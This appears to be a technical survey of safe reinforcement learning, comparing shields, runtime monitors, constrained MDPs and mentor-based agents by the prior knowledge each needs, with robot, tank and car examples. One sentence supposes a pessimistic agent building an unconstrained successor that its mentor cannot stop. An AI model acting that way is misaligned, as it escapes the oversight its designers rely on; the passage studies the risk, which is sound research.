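# Shields, runtime monitors and learned constraints: how much an agent's safety depends on prior knowledge of its environment

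## What must each method know, and what does it promise?

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, such as a factory floor, a power grid or the inside of a computer, and picks an action. Some actions do irreversible damage, and engineers have two broad ways to keep an agent from taking them. They can describe beforehand how the environment behaves and what must not happen, then check each action against that description. This gives firm guarantees as long as the description is correct. Or they can let the agent learn from experience which actions end badly. This requires no such description, but the agent usually learns that an action is dangerous by taking it. Many methods combine the two approaches, and what they can guarantee depends on the agent's *prior knowledge*, which is whatever the designer supplies before the agent acts, such as rules, a description of the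 environment, a safe starting behaviour or bounds on what can happen.

Much of the theory comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Its behaviour is called a *policy*, a rule that gives the action to take in each situation or the odds of taking each one. Theorists describe the environment as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. What happens next depends only on the present state and action. A basic learner starts without knowing these probabilities. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), it typically explores at random and repeats undesired actions many times before it finds a good policy.

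### A robot, a detour and a ledge

Consider a delivery robot that can take either a long detour with no risk or a short ledge, which it can walk fast or slowly. A fall ends the run with reward 0, and the owner allows at most 5% of runs to end in a fall.

| Choice | Reward on arrival | Chance of a fall | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ledge, slowly | 8 | 0.01 | 7.92 |
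| Ledge, fast | 10 | 0.1 | 9 |

A learner that maximizes only reward ends up walking fast, which earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 points on average but breaks the owner's limit twice over. Walking slowly meets the limit but earns 1.08 points less on average.

A designer can describe danger in several forms. A *specification*, such as "the robot never falls", states precisely what must never happen or must always hold. It is often written in temporal logic, a formal language with words such as "always" and "eventually". An *environment model* describes what each action can lead to, including, in this example, the chance of a fall. A *cost signal* is a number the agent receives that marks unsafe events, such as 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. Unlike a specification, which applies before the robot has ever fallen, a cost signal registers a fall only when it happens.

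### Hard, probabilistic and soft guarantees

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels of safety. They write a requirement as a function *c* of the state, the action and any outside disturbance, and the requirement is met when *c* ≤ 0. Under a hard guarantee, *c* ≤ 0 holds at every step. Under a probabilistic guarantee, it holds with at least a stated probability. A soft guarantee only discourages violations. The designer either imposes a penalty when *c* exceeds 0 or requires the expected total cost of a run to stay under a threshold.

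For the robot, a hard guarantee allows only the detour, while a 95% probabilistic guarantee also allows the slow walk. With a soft penalty, walking fast scores best below 12 points per fall, the slow walk between 12 and 292, and the detour above 292. A designer who does not know the chances of a fall cannot work out these thresholds in advance.

The exact wording of a limit also matters. Brunke and colleagues state the probabilistic level for each step, which is a weaker limit than it looks because risk accumulates over a run. A robot with a 0.1% chance of falling at each of 100 independent steps falls on about 9.5% of its runs. The owner's 5% limit covers whole runs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls this a joint chance constraint, one of seven common formulations it compares. The survey also gives an inequality that connects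 this constraint to expected cost: the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states. For the robot the two are equal, because a fall ends the run. When costs vary in severity, a limit on the average can allow a rare, severe failure. For example, an average cost of 1 per run is compatible with 99 harmless runs and one that costs 100.

The appropriate level depends on how much damage a violation would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard limits for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a car collision or a voltage excursion in a power grid. It accepts soft limits in simulation, when the constraint is only a preference, or when the system can recover from a violation. It recommends using both, with soft penalties during training and a hard filter on the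 agent's actions after deployment.

### Knowledge against guarantee

Brunke and colleagues also mapped the field on two axes, level of safety and reliance on data. Designers use data to make up for what they do not know about the dynamics (how the system moves from state to state), so one can also read the map as knowledge of the dynamics against strength of guarantee. Krasowski and colleagues read it this way and take from it the goal of a formal guarantee with as little system knowledge as possible.

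The hard guarantees on the map come from two groups of methods, both of which start from a model. One group uses a model of the robot and learns the remaining uncertainty from data. The other adds a certificate or filter to a controller trained without regard to safety. Some methods in both groups reach only the probabilistic level. Reinforcement learning methods that start without a model, and sometimes without the constraints, are at the soft level.

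Two of the review's own demonstrations illustrate this trade-off. In the first, a controller for a simulated quadrotor began with a model that put the craft's mass and moment of inertia at 150% of their true values. The controller quickly broke its position limit when it relied on that model alone, but stayed within the limit after a statistical correction tuned on 80 seconds of data. In the second, reinforcement learners used more than nine hours of simulated experience to balance a pole on a moving cart. All of them violated constraints during training, though the safety-aware ones did so far less often than the standard one. Because the tasks differ, these figures can't be used to compare the methods. The quadrotor result does show that a wrong model can be less safe than its user suspects, and that a little data can correct it enough to keep the craft within its limit.

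### Four kinds of prior knowledge

A safety guarantee depends on four things: knowing what counts as unsafe, knowing how the environment responds to the agent's actions, having a safe state to start from or fall back to, and being able to observe the relevant state. A single scale of knowledge would obscure these differences, because a designer may be able to describe the dynamics but have no safe fallback, or the reverse.

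Every method needs someone to define what counts as unsafe. A specification can define this for whole histories as well as for single states. For example, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) requires an agent in the video game Seaquest to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. An automaton with 31 states can count the steps, and the agent has broken the rule once the automaton reaches a state marked unsafe. A cost signal gives much less information. It may be only a yes-or-no label after each step, and it covers only situations the agent has already been in.

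Of these methods, a *shield* depends most on knowing how the world responds. It is computed from a model and a specification, and it blocks or replaces actions from which safety could no longer be ensured. The model can be an *abstraction*, a simplified version that keeps only what matters for safety, as long as it covers everything the real environment can do. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model conformant. For the robot, "Anyone on the ledge may fall, at any speed" is a conformant abstraction. Because it contains no probabilities, a shield built on it can only forbid the ledge, and the robot earns 5 instead of 7.92. Even a crude model like this can be hard to get in a complicated environment. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) calls complete and accurate models rare, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) says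 that the usual assumption of known dynamics seldom holds in practice.

Goodall and Belardinelli analyse the same scheme at three levels of knowledge of the transition probabilities. If the agent has the true probabilities, it keeps to its risk limit from the first step of training. If it estimates them by counting, the guarantee holds only after it has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number of tries grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so a tolerance ten times tighter takes a hundred times as many. Without an explicit model, the guarantee holds once learning has converged. At all three levels, the designer still labels the unsafe states, and every run must begin in a state where a backup policy can keep the risk under the limit.

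The last condition is a safe starting state. Krasowski and colleagues prove their basic guarantee by induction: the system begins in a state that has a safe action, and every action verified as safe leads to another such state. The proof doesn't cover a robot that is already slipping off the ledge when it starts.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, vary how much the designer knows about a safe policy. The dynamics are unknown in every case, and the agent observes costs as it learns. If the designer gives the agent a policy that satisfies every constraint with room to spare, along with that policy's expected costs, then with high probability every policy the agent runs while learning satisfies the constraints. Without those expected costs, the agent can estimate them cautiously and keep the same guarantee. If the designer knows only that such a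 policy exists, the agent has to find it and breaks constraints in the process, but the total violation stays under a constant however long learning continues. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, had found the same difference between having a safe policy and knowing only that one exists, for agents with a single objective.

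"Zero violation" in these results means that the expected cost of each policy stays within the limit, not that there are no accidents. A robot that always walks slowly still falls on one run in a hundred, but it never violates the 5% limit in this sense.

A safe policy is often easy to name. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, give the example of doing nothing, and Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller for a car. But doing nothing is not always safe. For example, a submarine that fails to resurface runs out of oxygen.

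Finally, the agent or its safeguard must be able to observe whatever safety depends on. Rules about the ledge are of little use to a robot whose camera cannot pick out the edge. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the full state to within a bounded precision. Brunke and colleagues assume direct, possibly noisy measurements, and list imperfect measurements among the open problems. Goodall and Belardinelli extend their scheme to screen images, using a neural network that learns to predict what comes next, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the network's predictions.

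### What remains when a method needs no model

Methods that researchers present as free of prior knowledge usually need no model of the dynamics. They still need a cost signal or an equivalent label, and the agent must be allowed to fail.

*Assured RL* (2020) describes an agent that crosses a grid and sometimes bumps into walls. Once the agent learns that an action leads to a bump, it permanently discards that action, so its count of violations levels off, though above zero. An ordinary learner keeps bumping into walls because it keeps trying random actions. The *Assured RL* agent does better, but it needs feedback on each bump to improve at all.

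The same pattern appears in larger systems. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds a shield without a system model and reports significantly fewer undesired explorations, but not zero. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021), the shield uses a world model that the agent has learned from data. This reduces unsafe behaviour during training, but the shield no longer offers a formal guarantee. The pattern also holds for constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping expected total cost under a limit. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the common algorithms typically guarantee the limit only in the long run and may violate it an unbounded number of times during training.

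Allowing an agent to fail requires a judgement that failures in its environment are acceptable, as they nearly always are in a simulator. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem of staying safe while learning in the real world "generally ill-posed" without prior knowledge. Its algorithm starts from an approximate model, a known bound on the model's error, and at least one policy that is safe under every dynamics within that bound.

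The remaining two families are runtime monitors and safety critics. A *runtime monitor* watches a running system and reports or stops violations of a specification. A *safety critic* is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to end in a violation. The families differ most in the assumptions they require about how the environment responds to the agent's actions and about a safe start or *fallback*, the action or controller that takes over when a safeguard rejects the agent's choice.

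| Method family | What counts as bad | How the world responds | Safe start or fallback | Sight of the state | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical shield | Specification | Abstraction covering all real behaviour | Start from which safety is possible | Safety-relevant state | Hard, from the first step |
| Shield with known probabilities, as in Goodall and Belardinelli | Specification | Exact transition probabilities | Start with risk under the limit | Full state | Probabilistic, from the first step |
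| Runtime monitor | Specification | Little or nothing | Fallback, if it is to intervene | Events named in the specification | Detection; prevention only if it can act in time |
| Learned shield, as in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Specification | Probabilities estimated from samples, with error bounds | Safe way to gather samples, or permission to fail | Full state | Probabilistic, with high confidence, after enough samples |
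| Shield on a learned world model, as in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* | Specification and labelled experience | Nothing beforehand | Permission to fail | High-dimensional observations | Fewer violations, no formal guarantee |
| Safe exploration from a rough model, as in Vignola and colleagues | Cost function and limit | Approximate model with bounded error | One policy safe under all models within the bound | Full state | Expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability |
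| Constrained MDP with a known safe policy, as in Li and colleagues | Cost signal and limit | Nothing beforehand | Policy that meets the limit with room to spare | Full state | Expected cost within the limit for every policy run, with high probability |
| Standard constrained MDP | Cost signal and limit | Nothing beforehand | Permission to fail | State or observations | Soft, after training |
| Safety critic | Cost signal | Nothing beforehand | Permission to fail; often a learned fallback | State or observations | Usually soft |

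Each promise holds only if the knowledge behind it is true. Brunke and colleagues list checking such assumptions before a robot starts work as one of the field's open problems. If rain raised the risk of the slow walk from 0.01 to 0.06, a shield computed from the old figure would still allow that walk, and more than 5% of runs on the ledge would end in a fall.

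## Can an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings learn without accidents?

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Trying either action risks permanent low reward, so the agent can only guess. If heaven gives 1 point per step and hell gives 0, a wrong guess loses *T* − 1 points over *T* steps, so guessing loses about half of the available reward on average. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the agent can find out which action is good only by taking one.

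### An agent that tries everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that any agent that explores enough to guarantee that it eventually behaves optimally faces a problem like that of the two unmarked doors. Their proof covers any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including one that hides part of its state or changes over time. The environment never restarts.

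The theorem's first premise is that the agent is *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every computable environment, the value of its policy converges to the best value attainable from its current position. A policy's value is the expected reward from now on, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. This standard is lenient, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as possible there.

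The second premise, the "No Heaven" assumption, is that in the true environment no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often. The proof needs this premise because an agent that already receives the maximum has no reason to look for anything better.

These premises imply that the agent must try everything, over and over. Suppose the delivery robot passes the ledge every day but, after walking it fast 99 times, never does so again. A second environment is identical except that the hundredth fast walk brings maximal reward forever. The robot sees the same history in both environments, so it behaves the same way. In the second, the best attainable value is 1 every time the robot passes the ledge, but the robot's own value stays below 1 by some fixed amount. The robot is therefore not optimal there, which contradicts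 the first premise. The argument works for any number in place of 99 and for any computable sequence of actions, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

Suppose that whenever a certain recurring situation comes up, some sequence of actions would destroy the agent with probability at least ε. The agent carries out that sequence infinitely often, and its chance of surviving *N* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε = 0.01, that is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500, and it tends to zero as *N* grows. Otherwise, the agent at some point becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent that could not destroy itself even if it tried would have lost much of its ability to act. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital, where even a pen is dangerous. So with probability 1, the agent ends up either destroyed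 or incapacitated.

The theorem sets no time by which this happens, and a real machine might wear out first. It also requires the agent to be optimal in every computable environment, including absurd ones in which the hundredth reckless walk brings an enormous reward. The argument does not apply to an agent that can dismiss such environments as too unlikely. One such agent is AIXI, an idealised agent that gives every computable environment some prior probability, favours the simple ones, and maximises expected reward.

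Cohen and colleagues give a small example in which a Bayesian agent of this kind stops exploring. A familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. A second action gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 per step from then on, but the agent initially assigns a probability of one half to that time never coming. At the first step, trying the second action is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward is 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries it again.

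Giving up may keep the agent from being destroyed, but only if its prior beliefs make it cautious about the right things. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) points out that the prior can steer AIXI into traps as well as away from them. The agent's safety then depends on its prior beliefs, just as it depends on the designer's prior knowledge in other approaches.

### Assuming that mistakes are recoverable

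Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming an *ergodic* environment, where the agent can always get from any state to any other. Another common assumption is that someone resets the agent at the end of each run. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) observes that in problems without lasting states, a limit on how bad a single reward can be has the same effect. Under any of these assumptions, the agent can try everything because later gains make up for early losses.

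Cohen and colleagues argue that an algorithm that assumes every mistake is recoverable can fail catastrophically when one is not. Theoretical results often hold even when their simplifying assumptions are slightly wrong. For example, an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise usually does only a little worse on another kind.

Researchers can also make this assumption implicitly through the way they score an agent. They usually measure *regret*, the gap between the reward the agent collects and the reward some reference policy would have collected. If they compare the two only in the states the agent actually reaches, an agent in hell has zero regret there, since no policy could do better. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the reference policy in the same state and run them separately, which gives the agent in hell a regret of *T* − 1.

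*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every policy the agent uses while learning, not just the final one, to be safe indefinitely, because nobody can stop a run before the task is finished.

### The price of ignorance

When an agent can survive its accidents, one can calculate how many it needs to learn. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent with a fixed list of actions and a signal that reports damage after each try. Under a zero-risk rule, any action with a positive chance μ of damage is unsafe. The agent keeps choosing from its list and permanently removes an action the first time it causes damage. *Exposure* is the number of times the agent takes unsafe actions, whether or not damage follows.

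An unsafe action first causes damage on its *n*th try with probability (1 − μ)ⁿ⁻¹μ. This is a geometric distribution with mean 1/μ. The agent never takes an action again after it causes damage, so it tries each unsafe action at most 1/μ times on average. Expected exposure is therefore at most the sum of 1/μ over all unsafe actions, however long the agent runs.

For the delivery robot, walking fast has μ = 0.1 and walking slowly has μ = 0.01. The robot therefore needs about 10 fast walks and 100 slow ones, and falls once at each speed, before only the detour is left. If it picks at random among the options still on its list, this takes about 211 runs on average, including 101 by the detour. Even after 300 slow walks, the robot has about a 1 in 20 chance of not having fallen, in which case it still counts the slow walk as safe.

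It is easier to find out which actions are unsafe than which one is best. In standard problems of this type, regret keeps growing for as long as the agent learns, whereas exposure stops at a fixed number. But the agent still has one accident per unsafe action, so an agent with a thousand separate ways to cause damage has a thousand accidents. The robot can learn this way only if someone picks it up after each fall, and the calculation no longer applies if the first fall destroys it.

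The zero-risk rule also discards the slow walk, which the owner's 5% limit allows. To keep it, the robot has to estimate each action's risk instead of discarding the action after one fall. Castellano and colleagues use a sequential test, which updates the evidence after every try and discards an action once the evidence against it is strong enough. The designer chooses a margin below the limit and an acceptable chance of discarding a safe action. With a margin of 4 percentage points and a 5% chance of error, the test keeps the slow walk with probability at least 95%, and their formula allows about 74 fast walks on average before the robot discards the fast walk. The test may never settle the status of an action whose risk lies between 1% and 5%.

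Damage may also come late. A robot that steps onto an icy slope may be certain to slide off several moves later, so stepping onto the slope was the unsafe action. In the method of Castellano and colleagues, the agent marks an action as unsafe if it causes damage or can lead to a state in which every action is already marked. The expected number of samples stays finite, but their bound grows with the delay, the number of state-action combinations, and the rarity of the least likely transition.

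An agent can estimate transition probabilities from its own experience, or it can be trained with a Lagrangian method, which adjusts a penalty until the agent respects its limit. Both approaches need data about unsafe actions, and someone or something has to take those actions, so neither approach prevents accidents during learning.

### A safe policy to start from

One way to avoid accidents during learning is to give the agent a policy that is already safe. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Bernasconi and co-authors showing that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both satisfy its constraints in every round and keep regret growing more slowly than time, even in simple problems with a handful of actions and no changing state. The algorithm from Stradi and colleagues avoids this limit by choosing at random in each run between the known safe policy and a more ambitious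 one. It sets the odds by assuming the worst about the ambitious policy.

The robot example shows why this works. The robot knows that the detour carries no risk, but at first it must assume that a ledge walk always ends in a fall. It can still take the ledge on 5% of runs, because the expected number of falls per run is at most 0.05 however dangerous the ledge is. Once the data show with high confidence that the risk is at most 10%, the robot can take the ledge on half of its runs. When that bound drops to 5%, it can take the ledge on every run.

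The method needs the known policy to leave some slack, because if that policy already used up the whole 5%, the robot would have no room to experiment. Stradi and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than the square root of the number of runs does worse as the slack shrinks. As Liaw and Plaut point out, the method also needs a limit on how much harm one run can do. If a falling robot could kill a passer-by, a 5% chance of a ledge walk might already be too much.

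When the designer tolerates no risk at all, the agent needs both a known safe policy and a way to learn something about untried actions from the safe ones. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves that without the second, the agent can never leave its initial set of safe actions, and its regret grows in proportion to time. Suppose that, unlike in the original example, the slow walk carried no risk and earned 8 points. A robot that takes only the detour never finds this out, and earns 3 points fewer than it could on every run.

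The usual remedy is to assume that similar situations carry similar risks. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies this assumption to a rover exploring unknown terrain. The algorithm uses a statistical model in which safety varies smoothly, so measurements in one place also help predict the safety of neighbouring places. The rover takes an action only after the algorithm has established from this model that the action is safe and will not leave the rover stuck.

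Liaw and Plaut study how much an agent can learn from similarity between situations when its only safe option is to do nothing. In each round the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy that works in familiar situations. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit, and it changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. They prove that an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution does not help if every situation is far from anything familiar. The agent then faces the same dilemma as in Heaven or Hell, because abstaining forever may forgo a steady gain and committing even once may be ruinous.

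Between these extremes, the algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar case, and stops wherever the evidence shows harm. Its average regret per round tends to zero when situations come from a fixed distribution. The regret bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

### Asking a mentor

A second option is to let the agent ask someone who knows the environment. Cohen and colleagues followed their theorem with an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because it starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of a handover tends to zero. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor.

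The researchers tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Mentee's guarantee covers only exploration, so it may still generalise badly and destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs.

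*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help. It shows that, in the general case, if the number of questions grows more slowly than time, the worst-case probability of catastrophe tends to 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a tiny risk of catastrophe, and the agent can't use an answer about one section to choose an action in another. If the agent takes a million steps across 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions, it must guess in at least 9,000 sections, where it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000.

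The same paper shows that two assumptions together rule out such cases. One is that the mentor's policy is learnable, meaning that it belongs to a simple enough class of policies and the agent knows that class. A standard measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The VC dimension must be finite, and situations must not be concentrated too heavily in a few places, although a stricter measure of simplicity removes the need for the second condition. In the worst case above, the sections vary independently and their number keeps growing, so no finite VC dimension is large enough.

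The other assumption is *local generalisation*. If the mentor's action is safe in one situation, taking it in a similar situation increases the risk by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

The agent learns to imitate the mentor. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough situation, and if not, it asks the mentor. Learnability keeps its mistakes rare, and similarity limits the harm from each one. As the time horizon grows, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe relative to the mentor's therefore tends to zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks.

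Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. Regret and the number of questions both grow at most like *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), apart from constants and logarithms, where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The exponent is always below 1, so the agent eventually becomes self-sufficient. The table leaves out the constants.

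| Dimensions | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Steps until the agent asks on 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | about 32,000 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 0.833 | 100,000 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 0.955 | about 534,000 | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.995 | about 934,000 | 10²⁰² |

At one decision per second, 10²² steps would take more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. These are upper bounds, so a real agent might ask far less often, but the theorem guarantees very little for an agent that describes its situation with a hundred numbers. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large. The bounds are this weak because the agent has to ask in every neighbourhood of the space of situations, and the number of neighbourhoods grows exponentially with the dimension. Plaut and colleagues note that a 2012 analysis by Ortner and Ryabko arrives at the same exponent even though it assumes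 that all errors are recoverable, so danger is not the cause. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it need not cover the whole space with questions.

Plaut and colleagues describe their agent as starting with no prior knowledge of the environment, but it must still be given a mentor, a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and a reliable way to measure how similar two situations are. The last is equivalent to perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which they list as a major open problem. The agent is also compared with its mentor, so it will be careless if the mentor is.

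### Pessimism about anything new

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent needs no measure of distance. Like AIXI, it maximises expected reward under a prior that covers all computable environments. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also believes a large loss, −*L*, is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from change and much to lose, which is why the title refers to "golden handcuffs". When something simple to describe happens for the first time, the agent cannot rule out that the event will bring −*L* from then on, so its expected value drops. If the value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. The agent also hands over control at random, less and less often, to learn from what the mentors do.

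Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against the best mentor grows roughly as *T* to the power 2/3, regardless of dimension. The expected number of handovers for safety stays below a fixed limit. If *L* is large enough, the agent acting on its own is never the first to cause a given simple event. A simple event is one that a short computer program can recognise, and the required *L* doubles with each additional bit of that program.

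The agent treats all novelty alike, so it also avoids new things that would be good, such as results no mentor could achieve. It might build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop. No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior is not computable.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows when a learned approximation to a finite-horizon version of the agent would make the same decisions about handing over control as the exact version. The two agree whenever the true value is further from the threshold than (*L* + 1) times the prediction error, plus any planning error. An agent's value can never exceed 1, so it is at most 2 above the threshold of −1. Guarding against an event that takes 20 bits to describe requires an *L* of about a million, even before counting an unknown constant in the theorem. The prediction error must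 then stay below about two in a million for this result to guarantee that a confident agent keeps control when it should.

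## How does a shield turn a model into a guarantee?

If a designer can describe how an environment behaves, a computer can work out which actions are dangerous before the agent starts, without relying on a mentor or accidents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this for a reinforcement learner. One of its examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and has to learn from experience which water levels save energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and every valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear.

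### From rules to allowed actions

The designer starts by writing the rules in linear temporal logic, in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The rule against overflowing is G(level < 100). One of the two valve rules is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), which means that if the valve is open now and closed one second from now, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. All the rules must be *safety specifications*, meaning any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The tank eventually fills up" is not a safety specification, because a tank that has stayed half empty for a year could still fill up tomorrow.

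A program then translates the rules into a *safety automaton*, a simple machine that reads the observation and the action at each step. It stores only what is needed to check the rules, such as how long ago the valve last moved, and enters an error state as soon as the history breaks a rule. A second automaton, the abstraction, describes how the tank can behave. It tracks the water level but not energy use, and it contains no probabilities. The level can rise by any amount from 0 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and fall by any amount from 0 to 1 litre per second when it is closed.

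The program combines the two automata into a game, which has 602 states for the tank. In each round, an imaginary opponent picks the environment's next move from those the abstraction allows, and the agent then chooses an action. The agent loses if the safety automaton ever reaches its error state. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can avoid ever losing, however the opponent plays.

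*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, explains how to find this region by working backwards. The program first marks every state in which the agent has lost. It then marks every state from which the opponent can force the game into a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region. The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to lies in that region.

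For the tank, the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and none out, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the tank to 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty a tank containing 3 litres. The program derives both limits from the rules and the flow rates; neither is written in the rules themselves.

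### Why the calculation needs a model

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The rule only forbids going over the edge, but the car has to brake long before it gets there. If it travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop. At that speed, a car 39 metres from the edge has not yet broken the rule but can no longer avoid breaking it. Calculating the stopping distance requires a model of the brakes. A monitor that has the rule but no such model can report a violation only when the car goes over.

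The model can be inaccurate as long as its errors make the shield more cautious. If the designer assumes that the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the shield lets the car drive at full speed until it is 25 metres from the edge, and the car goes over at about 12 metres per second. If the designer assumes 4, the shield makes the car brake at 50 metres, which is earlier than necessary, but the car stops in time.

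### The guarantee and its premises

The resulting guarantee is conditional. No run ever breaks the rules, during training or afterwards, provided that

- the specification covers every outcome the designer wants to prevent,
- the abstraction covers everything the environment can do,
- the run starts in the winning region,
- the shield receives correct information about the state, and
- every action passes through the shield before it takes effect.

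None of these premises is about the learner, so the guarantee holds whether the agent is trained or acts at random.

The guarantee assumes that the shield has correct information, which is easy to overlook. When Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent in Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen, while the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers aboard from the simulator's internal state. The agent never broke its two rules about when to surface, and shielding did not lower its score. On a real submarine, the shield would have to get this information from sensors.

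When the abstraction is wrong, the shield can stop working. The shield only has to work in environments that match its model, so the agent automatically wins the game if the environment does something the abstraction rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues call this outcome a *paradise state*. Suppose a burst pipe adds 5 litres to the tank in one second. A shield built exactly as they describe moves to the paradise state and allows every action from then on, because the agent can no longer lose the game. An engineer can avoid this by treating arrival in the paradise state as an alarm and switching to a fallback.

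Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that a shield blocks no more than it must. For every blocked action, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything seen so far, the action would create a risk that no later choice could remove. So if a shield is too cautious, it is because the abstraction is too coarse, and the designer can safely relax the shield only by supplying a more precise abstraction.

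### Masking, replacement and projection

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. Under *masking*, the agent picks only from the allowed actions. Suppose the delivery robot would choose the detour, the slow walk and the fast walk with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the mask removes the fast walk, the other two probabilities rise to 0.4 and 0.6. Under *replacement*, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, picked at random or by a failsafe controller. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions, and their shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. Under *projection*, the shield carries out the safe action closest to the agent's choice.

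The three methods are easiest to tell apart when actions are numbers. Suppose an agent can steer by up to 10 degrees either way, only angles up to 4 degrees either way are safe, and the agent chooses 7. Projection changes this to 4. Replacement changes it to either a failsafe action, such as 0 for driving straight on, or a random safe angle. The form of masking that Krasowski and colleagues propose for such cases scales the full range of angles down to the safe range, so 7 becomes 2.8.

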